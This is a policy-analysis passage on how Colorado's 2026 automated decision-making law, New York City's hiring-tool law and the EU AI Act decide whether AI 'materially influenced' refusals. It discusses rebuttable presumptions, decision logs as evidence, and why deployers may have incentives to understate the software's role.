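A refused applicant still needs to know whether the AI output changed her own result, and a new Colorado law makes a set of duties depend on the answer. Governor Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189 on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose*. The law replaces a 2024 act that never took effect. From 1 January 2027, landlords, employers, lenders and others in the state must determine for each refusal whether their software "materially influenced" the decision.

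### What the act requires

Under the definition in the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), an output must be a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision, meaning more than a trivial one. It must also affect the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending, or by "otherwise meaningfully altering" how the deployer decides. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

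The second part is harder to apply than it looks because a court could reasonably read "affects the outcome" in two ways. The phrase sounds like the but-for test, under which an applicant who would have lost anyway has no claim. But the examples describe what software does during the process, which suggests that a score could count if it changed how a manager read a file, even if it didn't change her decision.

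If an output meets both parts, the deployer must give the thirty-day role statement described earlier and the notice before use. A prominent public posting is enough for the notice. With the role statement, the deployer must explain how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and what personal data the system used. It must also tell the person that she can obtain and correct factual data, and can ask for human review as far as that is commercially reasonable. Zweifel-Keegan notes that Colorado has no minimum size for deployers, whereas California exempts many smaller businesses, so a landlord with a dozen apartments may have to do all this.

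An applicant can't easily enforce these duties herself. According to its summary, the bill as introduced left enforcement to the attorney general, gave a deployer 60 days to fix a violation where possible, and created no new right for individuals to sue.

The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (August 2026) require the role statement to cover the system's purpose, its part in the decision, and the part that human reviewers and other systems played. In one quite informative example, an employer tells a rejected candidate that an automated score counted equally with the scores from her interviewers. In a much less informative one, a charity that helps people buy homes tells an applicant that it used an automated system and that an employee reviewed the decision, which would be equally true if the employee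 had never changed a result.

The draft goes further on reasons, requiring a deployer to state the principal ones specifically and to disclose any score they rest on. The deployer must also name any fact that led to automatic denial, such as a credit score of 580. A deployer that can't explain how its system influenced the decision is in breach, so a landlord can't excuse a vague letter by saying that the supplier keeps the software's workings secret.

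The rules leave a sizeable gap for tenants and borrowers. Many landlords buy their scores from screening companies, and federal law often requires a notice when they refuse someone because of such a report. Under the August draft, a landlord who sends that notice complies by adding the information about rights and how to ask for more, and doesn't have to include the role statement. The act itself is stricter for lenders, whose federal notice is enough only if it also satisfies the state's disclosure requirements.

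### Two meanings of "de minimis"

The act doesn't define a de minimis factor. In the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the attorney general's office offered two definitions, Standard 1 (here called the "trivial-impact standard") and Standard 2 (the "substantial-factor standard"), and asked the public to choose. The law firm Seyfarth called the definition the most important question left open.

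| | Trivial-impact standard | Substantial-factor standard |
|---|---|---|
| When the output is de minimis | Its impact was only "trifling, trivial, or incidental" | It was "not a substantial factor" |
| If other factors mattered more | That alone doesn't make the output de minimis | The output may be de minimis if independent factors played a "significantly larger role" |
| What to consider | Whether the decision-maker saw the output first; whether the decision matches it; whether she saw the primary evidence; whether her judgement was independent | Whether she analysed other information; whether the output played a significantly smaller role; whether the other information fits the outcome; whether she knows the subject; whether she had authority to decide |

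Both standards come with the same presumption. The office would presume material influence if the software produced a score, ranking, recommendation or similar inference, or limited the options, and three conditions hold:

1. The output concerns the person the decision is about.
2. The decision-maker reviewed it before or during the decision, or software used it to screen what she saw.
3. The outcome is consistent with it.

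The deployer can then rebut the presumption, and the two standards differ most in the evidence they accept. Under the trivial-impact standard, the deployer can show that the decision-maker recorded her own judgement before the output was available, never viewed it, or decided against it. It can also rely on a documented cut-off that it applies consistently, such as a minimum grade, or on other persuasive evidence of independence. Under the substantial-factor standard, the deployer can show that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information, that the outcome fits that information, and that she had the authority and knowledge to base a decision on it.

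The trivial-impact evidence mostly concerns whether the AI's output entered into the manager's judgement. The substantial-factor evidence concerns the rest of the file and the manager's qualifications, and a deployer can supply all of it without mentioning the output. A manager may have read and understood the payslips, had full authority to accept the applicant, and still refused because of the score.

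### One refused tenancy

Suppose a woman applies to rent an apartment in Denver for $1,800 a month. She earns $4,500 a month, or 2.5 times the rent. The landlord prefers tenants who earn three times the rent but sometimes accepts less. Her previous landlord reports two late payments in three years, and her employer has written a warm letter. The landlord's own software gives her 41 out of 100 and labels her "high risk". A property manager sees the score, reads the file and rejects her application because her income is too low.

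The presumption applies, because the score is about her, the manager saw it before deciding, and the refusal matches it.

Under the trivial-impact standard, the landlord would struggle to show that the score had only a trivial impact. The manager recorded no judgement before she viewed the score, and she then followed it. The landlord has no fixed income rule, only a preference. It would need other persuasive evidence that she decided independently, and her having read the file probably isn't enough. The applicant should get a statement of the AI's role in the decision.

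Under the substantial-factor standard, the landlord can argue convincingly that the score was not a substantial factor. The manager read payslips and a reference, the low income fits the refusal, she lets apartments for a living, and nobody could overrule her. An investigator might still ask whether the score played a significantly smaller role than the income, but the landlord would say that it did, and the applicant would have no evidence to the contrary. The applicant would probably get no role statement, no right to correct her data and no human review.

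Changing the facts shows where the standards part:

| What happened | Trivial-impact standard | Substantial-factor standard |
|---|---|---|
| The manager looked only at the score | Act applies | Act applies |
| She saw the score, then read a file with points for and against | Act probably applies | Act probably doesn't apply |
| She saw the score, then read a file that gave no reason to refuse | Act applies | Act probably applies |
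| She read the file and wrote "refuse" before seeing the score | Act probably doesn't apply | Act probably doesn't apply |
| The landlord refuses everyone who earns less than three times the rent | Act probably doesn't apply | Act probably doesn't apply |
| Software showed her only the ten best-scoring applicants, and this one wasn't among them | Act applies | Act applies |

They differ only in the second row, but most disputes will probably arise there, because files usually contain some support for each side and software that shows a score tends to show it early.

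Neither standard depends on whether the score changed the outcome, which is what the applicant most wants to know. Two landlords could have identical files and logs for this refusal. The first usually accepts people who earn 2.5 times the rent, so without the score the manager would have accepted her. The second usually refuses them, so she would probably have been refused anyway. The trivial-impact standard would probably bring both refusals under the act, so some applicants would get an explanation even though the score made no difference to them. The substantial-factor standard would probably cover neither, so some applicants would get no explanation even though they would have been accepted without the score.

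I'd weigh those mistakes by what they cost.

An unnecessary explanation requires a letter from the landlord and perhaps a review, but a missing one can lose the applicant an apartment, since under the August draft a deployer must, where possible, suspend an adverse outcome while it corrects her data or reviews the decision. Landlords reply that unnecessary letters will far outnumber missing ones, and they may be right. At the invented bank, the flag changed the outcome in only 60 of 270 refusals.

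### The October draft and its critics

Business groups preferred the substantial-factor standard. AFSA urged the state to adopt it, and SIFMA supported a strengthened version. Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, compared the two standards and concluded that the substantial-factor standard would make it easier for deployers to argue that their technology falls outside the act.

The attorney general's office chose the substantial-factor standard in an interim draft dated 6 October. Crenshaw (2026) welcomed the choice in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce. The interim draft also allows rebuttal based on consistently applied cut-offs and other evidence from the time of the decision. The August version of the standard listed neither, so the office seems to have borrowed them from the standard it rejected.

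The U.S. Chamber of Commerce still objects to the presumption, arguing that it "conflates correlation with causation". A trained reviewer who reaches the software's conclusion on independent grounds meets the third condition simply because both were right. The Chamber's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* made a similar argument against the trivial-impact standard, and pointed out that the act requires the output both to be a factor in the outcome and to affect it.

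The Chamber is right that agreement doesn't prove influence, as the figures for the invented bank showed. But agreement alone doesn't trigger the presumption. The decision-maker must also have reviewed the output or seen a file that software had screened using that output. The presumption can be rebutted, and it puts the burden of proof on the party that holds the logs, as the Amsterdam appeal court did with Uber. Without it, the applicant would have to prove what the landlord's manager was thinking.

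Crenshaw's replacement would change the test more than the objection requires. The Chamber would drop the consistency condition and ask whether the decision-maker understood the subject, independently reviewed relevant information and could approve or reject the result. That is close to California's test of human involvement, and it would remove the output from a test meant to measure the output's influence. The Chamber also wants the office to exclude tools that apply criteria people set in advance, such as eligibility thresholds. That is reasonable for a rule about income, but if the threshold is a score of 50 and software calculates the score, the exclusion could take an automatic refusal out of the act.

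Consumer groups make the opposite objection, that the rules are too easy to evade. EPIC, a public interest research centre that works on privacy, filed joint comments with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. The comments call the rules a positive step but point to provisions that deployers can use to evade their responsibilities. Kara Williams, EPIC's counsel, testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". The refused tenancy supports this criticism of the substantial-factor standard, because the landlord avoids responsibility by showing that its manager opened the file, which almost any landlord can arrange.

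The choice also affects the law firms' disagreement about whether the new threshold is higher or lower than the 2024 act's "substantial factor" test. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, which discusses the proposal that preceded the bill, called the new threshold higher because the old test required only that the system assist the decision and be capable of changing it. "Non-de minimis" sounds like a lower bar than "substantial", but the office defined a de minimis factor as one that isn't substantial, which restores the word the legislature removed. A court may ask whether the office had the power to do so.

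At the office's hearing on 26 October, business groups asked for more time to comply and warned of conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The Chamber wants at least twelve months after publication. The office has offered only to focus early enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". It must adopt final rules before 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. In late November the October text still appeared to be the latest version.

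Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended after the AI company xAI sued in April 2026. But xAI challenged the 2024 act, which the legislature has since replaced, so it isn't clear how far the suit can delay the new act.

### Tools that only summarise, organise or draft

A landlord may not need to argue about influence if its software falls under an exclusion. Under the act, a tool isn't automated decision-making technology if a person uses it "solely" to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. A separate exclusion covers summarising, organising and presenting, but only if the system produces no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. The August notice relies on the first, broader exclusion, which has no such condition.

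Whether the tool is covered therefore depends mostly on the word "solely". A tool that condenses the applicant's file for the manager might write "two late payments in three years, both settled within a week", which is a summary. If it instead writes "a history of late payment", it is making a judgement about her, and the notice defines an inference to include any opinion or characterisation that the technology reaches. On a sensible reading, the tool is then no longer solely summarising. But the landlord can reply that its tool isn't covered technology in the first place, so the definition of an inference never applies.

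The influence of an omission is even harder to show, as with the asylum summaries discussed earlier. A summary that leaves out the employer's letter contains no opinion or false statement, yet the manager may refuse someone she would have accepted. The presumption covers outputs that screen what a decision-maker sees, which fairly describes a summary. But the exclusion removes the tool from scope before the presumption can apply.

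When an AI tool drafts letters, the test of its influence should be whether the manager had decided before the draft existed. A tool that turns her notes into a polite refusal letter has no influence on the refusal, but one that reads the file and has a refusal letter waiting when she opens it has in effect recommended refusal, whatever the landlord calls it. A log can show whether the decision or the draft came first.

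The act also excludes activities relating to fraud prevention, including identity checks. If software flags the applicant's payslips as possible forgeries and the manager refuses her, the landlord could argue that no duty arises, even though the flag may have been the only thing that counted against her.

### What a log can prove

Whichever standard the final rules contain, a dispute over one refusal will depend on what the landlord recorded at the time. Suppose its system kept this log:

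| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:02:05 | Manager opens the list of applicants, which shows a red marker beside the woman's name |
| 14:02:40 | Manager opens the score page: 41 out of 100, high risk |
| 14:03:10 | Manager opens the payslips |
| 14:04:00 | Manager opens the previous landlord's reference |
| 14:04:50 | Manager enters a refusal: "Income too low for the rent" |

The most useful entry would be the manager's own judgement, written before she saw any output, but the record doesn't have one. If she had written "accept" after reading the file, then refused after seeing the score, the score would almost certainly have changed the outcome, unless she learned something else in between. The score almost certainly wouldn't have changed the outcome if she had already written "refuse".

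A landlord can fake this record by letting managers see the score on another screen before they enter their first judgement. It can also have them enter "refuse" for everybody as a placeholder, so that no refusal looks like a change of mind. Both tricks can be detected across many files. If first judgements match the software 99% of the time, somebody is probably seeing the scores early. If managers first refuse 80% of applicants and finally refuse 30%, the first entries are not real judgements. Even an honest record can mislead, because an experienced manager's first judgement may be influenced by past use of the software.

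Viewing logs are good for ruling out influence. If nobody opened the output and it appeared nowhere else, it can't have swayed the manager directly. But in the log above, she saw a red marker 35 seconds before she opened the score page. A system that recorded only visits to that page would have missed the marker, and if she had skipped the page, the landlord could have truthfully reported that she never viewed the score. A printout, a shared login or a remark from a colleague would leave no entry either. Nor does her opening the score page prove that the score affected her decision.

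Time spent on a file is also one-sided evidence. The manager refused 100 seconds after opening the payslips. If those documents ran to 3,000 words, a normal reader would have needed about twelve minutes, so she can't have read them all. A long time proves much less, because a manager can leave a file open without reading it. If a landlord sets a minimum time per file, managers will keep files open for exactly that long, whether or not they read them.

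The list of documents she opened can expose a false reason. She never opened the employer's letter, so the landlord can't claim that she weighed it. If she had written that the bank statements worried her but the log showed she hadn't opened them, that reason would be false or would have come from somewhere else, perhaps the software. But a manager can click through every document in ten seconds, and the substantial-factor standard gives her a strong motive to do so, because the landlord's defence rests on her having reviewed other information. Payslips opened before she saw the score are also better evidence of independence than payslips opened afterwards, when she may have been looking for a reason to refuse.

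A reviewer's written reasons are the only record of how she weighed the evidence. Some systems ask for them only when she overrides the software. This makes following the software easier than overriding it, and it leaves no reasons on file for the decisions in which the software's influence is in dispute. Colorado's August draft avoids this mistake where it requires records. The reviewer must give a written justification whether she approves, modifies or overrides the output, and the deployer must also keep timestamps and records of the evidence available to her, her training and her authority.

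A stated reason is better evidence that the manager made the decision if it contains something the software didn't supply. "Income too low for the rent" might be the manager's own view or the main factor on the score page. "Her income won't cover the rent once the $600 car loan on her March statement is paid" is harder to copy from a score. But specific reasons are now weaker evidence, because a language model can read the file after the refusal and write a plausible one. The landlord might even say that the tool is exempt because it only drafts text. An investigator should check when the reason was entered and whether the manager had opened the document it mentions.

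These record-keeping rules cover the human review that a person can request after a refusal. For the original decision, the act requires only records reasonably necessary to show compliance. A landlord that considers its score trivial might keep no records, but it would then have little evidence to rebut the presumption. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that the master's student Kerry Thornhill filed on the rules in October, asks for records of what human reviewers actually considered. Such records make at least as much sense for the original decision as for the review.

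### Evidence from outside the file

Other applicants' files can help when the log doesn't show whether the AI influenced the decision. If the landlord accepted four of five recent applicants who earned about 2.5 times the rent and had good scores, low income is a poor explanation for this refusal. If it refused four of the five despite their good scores, the manager's reason looks genuine. The accepted applicants may have had better references, though, and a small landlord may have nobody similar on file. Such a comparison is still hard to fake, because the landlord would have had to make inconvenient decisions about other people months earlier.

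The human review can supply a second comparison. Under the August draft, the reviewer may not have help from automated decision-making technology and should, where feasible, be someone who didn't make the original decision and isn't a subordinate of the person who did. Her decision comes close to showing what the landlord would have decided without the score. But she isn't the same manager, she knows that a colleague refused the applicant, and she may have new evidence. She also doesn't always reconsider the whole file. In one of the draft's examples, a shop refuses a customer a credit card, and the reviewer only has to confirm that the software worked and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold. The apartment applicant also has a right to this review only if the landlord first accepts, or the attorney general establishes, that the score materially influenced the refusal.

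An investigator could give the applicant's file, without the AI's score or the manager's decision, to ten of the landlord's other managers. If nine would have accepted the applicant, the score probably made the difference, though the manager who refused her may be stricter than the rest.

Logs can also turn an average into something closer to an individual answer. Suppose the invented bank asks its officer to write a first judgement on all 1,000 applications before she sees any flag. Of the 270 flagged applicants she refuses, 60 turn out to be people she had first meant to approve. The bank then checks how long she spent on each file after the flag appeared:

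| Time spent after the flag appeared | She changed her mind | She had already meant to refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under two minutes | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Two minutes or more | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| All flagged refusals | 60 | 210 | 270 |

Based on the average alone, a flagged applicant has a 22% chance of having lost her loan because of the flag. If her log shows a review of under two minutes, the chance is 40 out of 70, or 57%. If it shows a longer review, the chance is 20 out of 200, or 10%. The bank could apply these figures to later refusals that have no first judgement on record, provided that officers keep working the same way. They may not, because writing a judgement first can weaken the flag's influence, and officers who learn that short reviews look suspicious will take longer.

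A 57% chance would be enough in most civil disputes, where a court only has to decide which account is more likely. It would be weak grounds for ordering the bank to lend, but it is more than enough for requiring a sentence in a letter, such as "An officer saw the flag and refused your application less than two minutes later". The bank can take that sentence straight from its log without claiming to know what the officer would otherwise have done.

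## Whether a scaled duty rewards understating the AI's role

The bank keeps the log of the AI's role in a decision and also writes the letter explaining that decision. If a larger role requires a longer explanation, the bank has a reason to understate the AI's role. Understating it saves money, but the bank can also save money by actually reducing the AI's role, which some legislators would welcome.

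### What a bank can do instead of explaining

Suppose a bank's software refuses 10,000 loan applications a year and no employee opens the files. A new law requires the bank to explain each refusal unless a person really made the decision. Each explanation costs $15, mostly for staff to answer follow-up questions, so explaining every refusal costs $150,000 a year. All figures in this example are illustrative.

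| Response | Cost per year | Effect on the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Explain every refusal | $150,000 | She learns why the software refused her |
| Real human review | $100,000 | Somebody weighs her case before the bank refuses her |
| Token review | $3,300 | An employee's name appears on the same refusal |
| Less use of AI | Whatever the software was saving | Officers decide, for better or worse |
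| Understatement | Almost nothing | She gets a misleading letter |

In the real review, an officer who earns $40 an hour spends 15 minutes on each file and can reverse the result. This takes 2,500 hours and costs $50,000 less than explaining the decisions, so the exemption gives the bank a reason to pay for real review, as supporters of the narrow view intend. In the token review, the officer spends 30 seconds per file confirming what the software proposed.

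Legislators plainly want real review, and the tests of human involvement in Europe and California are meant to distinguish it from token review. Reduced use of AI is harder to judge. A bank that drops a score to avoid the paperwork helps its applicants if the score was biased, but not if the score was accurate and the bank goes back to its officers' hunches. Nobody defends token review or understating the AI's role, yet these are by far the cheapest options, and a regulator who reads only the letters can't tell them from real review.

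### When understatement pays

Suppose the regulator fines a bank $1 million when it catches understatement. Understating saves the bank $150,000, so a bank that cares only about money will understate unless the chance of detection is above 15%, where the expected fine equals the saving. By the same arithmetic, it will choose token review over real review unless the chance is above about 10%.

Most banks have other reasons to be truthful. Employees may object, a customer may sue, and the managers may be honest. The calculation measures how strong an incentive the rule gives banks to understate the AI's role, but not how many of them will do it.

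A minimum duty weakens that incentive. If the bank must spend $5 on a short explanation for every use of software, however minor, understating saves only $10 per refusal, or $100,000 a year, and is no longer profitable once the chance of detection passes 10%. Making the full explanation $5 cheaper would have the same effect, because the incentive depends on the difference in cost between the two explanations. Under a duty that depends only on stakes, that difference disappears.

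A sliding scale can reward understatement as much in total as a threshold does, although supporters of a graded duty expect it to be safer. Suppose the score's influence ranges evenly from 0% to 100% across 100 such banks, and each bank understates it by 5 points. If the law requires a full explanation above 50% and nothing below, only the five banks between 50% and 55% gain, but each saves the full $150,000. If the cost of the explanation rises in proportion to the score's influence, nearly every bank can gain, but each saves only $7,500. The total saving is about $750,000 under both rules.

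The scale does less damage to applicants, because a letter that is slightly too short is better than none, but it is harder for the regulator to enforce. Even the randomised trial of 2,000 applications described earlier could only place a 20-point effect between 14 and 26 points, so an inspector could not prove that a bank had understated the effect by 5 points. A $1 million fine for such a small misstatement would also look absurd, and with a proportionate fine of $50,000, the detection rate needed to deter a bank is again 15%.

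### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly audit for race and gender bias, publish the results and notify job applicants. According to the city code on American Legal Publishing's website, the law covers tools whose score, classification or recommendation an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The law's duties concern audits and notices more than explanations, but this threshold raises the same problem of rewarding employers who understate the tool's role.

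The city's consumer protection agency then narrowed the phrase by rule. Under the text in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, an unofficial copy, a tool counts only if the employer does one of the following:

- relies solely on its output, with no other factors;
- gives its output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses its output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's.

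The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT 2022), a digital rights group, objected that the proposed version was narrower than the statute. The objection still applies to the final rule. A score that counts for a third of a hiring decision substantially assists it in the ordinary sense of the words, but it may not qualify under the rule.

An employer can also avoid the law without changing how it hires. Suppose it gives the software's score a weight of 40%, the interview 35% and experience 25%. The score has the largest weight, so the law applies. If the employer merges the interview and experience into one "hiring manager's assessment" worth 60%, the score no longer has the largest weight and the law stops applying, although every candidate would get the same result. Merging factors can change a ranking based on Shapley values in the same way.

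Companies judge for themselves whether they meet the definition, as Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains. For Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for evidence of compliance by 391 employers in October and November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes per employer looking through its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, as a job seeker might. They and the researchers found 18 published audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

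Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for an employer's silence, so they rightly don't conclude that about 95% of employers were evading the law. An employer may not use such a tool. It may have decided, correctly or not, that its tool is outside the law. It may have sent its notice by email or post, which the law allows but which the students couldn't see because they didn't apply for jobs. It may never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It may have an audit and be withholding it, or have published it somewhere hard to find. Only an employer that wrongly decided its tool played too small a part for the law to apply has understated the AI's role, and outsiders can't tell how many did. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can count employers that comply but not those that don't.

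The employers' replies are slightly better evidence. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An employer with no hiring software would truthfully say the same, so this doesn't prove understatement. But one employer published an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool fell outside the law, and others told applicants that they did not rely solely on such tools. Not relying solely on a tool doesn't by itself exempt it, since the law also covers a score that counts for more than any other factor. The statement reads like an attempt to make the software sound minor. Another company said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York, so the law reduced AI use in at least one case.

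Employers probably worried more about lawsuits than about the cost of a notice. The law sets no limit on bias, but a published audit with bad figures could help somebody bring a federal discrimination claim. Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for audits of tools within the law's scope and then declined to publish them. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits fell below 0.8, the level below which US regulators usually suspect discrimination, so employers may be withholding unfavourable audits. A full explanation from a bank might also reveal grounds for a lawsuit, so understating the AI's role could save the bank far more than $15 a letter.

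### What the auditors found

The New York State Comptroller audited how New York City enforced its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The audit, published in December 2025, called the enforcement "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a post on a technology vendor's blog, gives the fullest figures. City staff found one problem at 32 companies, where the state's auditors found at least 17. The city received two complaints in two years, and only three of the auditors' 12 test calls about the law reached the right place.

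If the auditors were right about all 17, the city caught roughly one problem in 17, or 6%, even among companies it had reviewed. In the illustration, understating the AI's role saves money on average unless the chance of detection exceeds 15%. New York's fine is also lower than the illustration's $1 million. At the maximum of $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation costs $547,500 a year, so a bank that saved $150,000 by understating would still save money on average unless its chance of detection exceeded 27%.

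Two complaints in two years is weak evidence of compliance, because applicants mostly don't know when software has screened them. According to a press release from the Comptroller, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI. An employer that treats itself as outside the law also omits the notice that might have led somebody to complain. The city has agreed to most of the audit's recommendations, which may raise the 6%. But to determine whether the law applies, an inspector who finds no notice would still have to establish how much weight the employer gave the score.

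### When the maker of the software decides

Under the European Union's AI Act, the *provider*, the company that develops the system, makes a similar judgement. The right to an explanation in Article 86 exists only for high-risk systems, but under Article 6(3), as set out in the European Commission's *Article 6*, a provider can treat its system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A provider that does this also removes the right to an explanation from applicants it doesn't deal with directly.

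The provider must show that the system does one of four limited jobs. In a bank, these might look as follows:

| Condition in Article 6(3) | Possible example |
|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Putting an applicant's documents in date order |
| Improving the result of finished human work | Correcting the grammar of an officer's refusal letter |
| Detecting patterns or deviations in past decisions, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it | Alerting a manager that an officer has become unusually strict |
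| A task that prepares for an assessment | Converting scanned payslips into searchable text |

No system that profiles people can use the exemption. A credit score is an automated evaluation of somebody's finances, so a provider can't claim the exemption by calling the score a minor input. This closes the loophole that employers in New York appear to have used most easily. Tools that summarise, extract and sort can still qualify, though their influence on an officer is the hardest to see.

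The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) narrow the exemption further. The Commission published them for comment on 19 May, after the Act's deadline of 2 February. Under the draft, a provider can't exempt a system just by requiring a human to take part, or by splitting it into several that look harmless. If a company sells a document reader, a summariser and a ranking tool that together materially influence a decision, the three count as a single system. The law firm Freshfields points out that a provider can still cite the kind of human involvement to argue that the system's job is limited. That is sensible, since a sorting tool matters less when an officer reads every document herself, but it gives providers a reason to overstate the human work in their manuals.

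The original Act also required providers to register exempted systems in a public EU database. The Commission proposed abolishing this requirement, but the Council and the Parliament restored it, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeps the requirement but deletes two of the items providers had to enter. These were the list of countries where the provider offers the system and a short summary of why the system is not high-risk, according to the earlier wording reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex II*. The provider must still name the condition it relies on for the exemption, according to the amended text in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*.

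An outsider can therefore learn that a company considers its tool "preparatory", but not why. The provider must document its full reasoning and give it to a national authority on request. The authority can then reclassify the system, and under the European Commission's *Article 80* it must fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. But it needs "sufficient reason" to open an evaluation, and the deleted summary was the easiest place to find one. Losing the summary does moderate harm, since a provider would have written it in its own favour, but a weak or copied justification is often the first sign of a bad claim. The obligations for these uses start on 2 December 2027, so nobody yet knows how many providers will claim the exemption.

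Providers judge a system by its intended purpose, but its influence depends on how a bank's officers use it. A vendor may sell a summariser in good faith as a preparatory tool, and officers with too many files may start refusing applicants on the summary alone. The Act shifts the provider's obligations to a deployer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, but it's doubtful whether officers who rely on a summary more than the vendor expected have changed its purpose.

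### A small role as a defence

Courts have sometimes allowed the use of AI only if its role was small. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to driving a car without its owner's consent and trying to flee a traffic officer. COMPAS, a commercial program whose maker kept its weights secret, rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned the rating when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score he could not examine. At a later hearing, the judge said that the score had only corroborated his own view and that he would have imposed the same sentence without it.

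In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the sentencing judge's account that the risk score had not changed the sentence. It held that judges may consider such scores but may not use them to decide whether to imprison somebody or for how long, and that they must give other factors that independently support the sentence. The judge's account may well have been true, since the state had linked the car Loomis had driven to a shooting. But he gave it after the challenge began, and nobody could test it. A Wisconsin judge who wants a sentence to survive an appeal now has good reason to write that the score played a supporting part. Virginia's judges were also free to ignore their scores, but the recommendation still changed their decisions near the cut-off.

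In *Haghshenas* (2023), a man who had been refused a Canadian work permit argued that the refusal came from Chinook, software that the immigration department uses to process applications. The Federal Court judge replied that a visa officer had made the decision. He accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input but considered this irrelevant to fairness, and he asked only whether the refusal was reasonable on the record. Under this approach, the department gains little by understating the software's role, because a larger role would not have changed the result.

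The *SCHUFA* judgment made the legal outcome depend on how much weight a credit score carries in a decision. SCHUFA responded publicly that most of its customers regarded the score as important but not usually decisive by itself. This may be consistent with the German court's finding, which covered only low scores. Law firms predictably advised companies to combine scores with other information, give staff real authority to depart from the scores, and document both.

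One bank can follow that advice by changing how it lends, in which case the judgment has improved matters. Another can follow it by adding a field to a form where officers tick "other factors considered". Both banks will have the same paperwork. The advice is proper, because a lawyer has to tell a client what the legal test is. The weakness is in the test, which a client can meet on paper alone.

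### Blaming the machine

Deployers sometimes want to exaggerate the AI's role. A loan officer can end an awkward conversation by saying "the system won't let me", and a manager accused of prejudice may want people to think a program made the decision. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger relied on wrong advice about bereavement fares from the airline's chatbot. The Canadian tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him. In the United States, the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a federal case over software that automatically rejected older job applicants, so blaming software is an unreliable defence there too.

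A scaled duty discourages this kind of exaggeration, which is a modest point in its favour. A bank that says its software made the decision owes the longest explanation, and in Europe the GDPR also requires it to justify an automated decision. Under a duty based only on stakes, blaming the software would not lengthen the explanation the bank owes.

Companies also exaggerate the role of AI to investors and customers. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. Regulators can therefore easily check a company's marketing against what it tells them. If a vendor advertises that its tool finds the best candidates but describes it as preparatory in the EU database, regulators should ask which description is true.

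Understating the AI's role also harms the bank's own officers. When a letter tells an applicant that an officer made the decision, that officer will face any complaint and perhaps a lawsuit. An officer who had four minutes per file and a target for agreeing with the score therefore has good reason to tell an inspector so, if the law protects her from dismissal.

### Remedies

A bank gains from understating the AI's role as long as the chance of detection multiplied by the fine is less than what the bank saves by doing so. Every proposed remedy changes one of these three numbers, and the remedies work better in combination.

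A minimum duty for any use of software reduces what a bank saves by understating the AI's role, by an amount that depends on the duty's cost. If the bank can generate a one-sentence statement from its log for 50 cents, the detection rate needed to deter understatement falls only from 15% to 14.5%. The sentence is still useful because some applicants will ask questions once they know software was involved. Without it, few people complain, as New York's two complaints in two years show. But a bank whose software only sorts documents would have to send 10,000 people a sentence they can't use, so a legislature would do well to exempt a short list of clerical tools by name. Illinois may provide some evidence on how such a duty works, because its human rights law has imposed notice duties specific to AI in employment since January 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

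Wright and colleagues would go further and base the law's scope on a tool's purpose. The law would cover any system that turns information about job seekers into a score or ranking, whatever the employer claims about its use. At present, two employers can use the same tool on the same candidate and only one of them has to publish an audit. The change would end that difference. The researchers concede that the present rule may also reward employers for relying less on the tool, and their change would end that reward too. A legislature could keep some of it by basing the right to an explanation on the tool's purpose and the explanation's content on the tool's role in the decision.

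Presumptions like Colorado's, and a burden of proof like the one the Amsterdam judges put on Uber, make a false account more likely to fail once somebody disputes it. They do little if token review is enough to rebut them. They also do not help an applicant who never suspects that software was involved, so they depend on the minimum duty to make such applicants aware of it.

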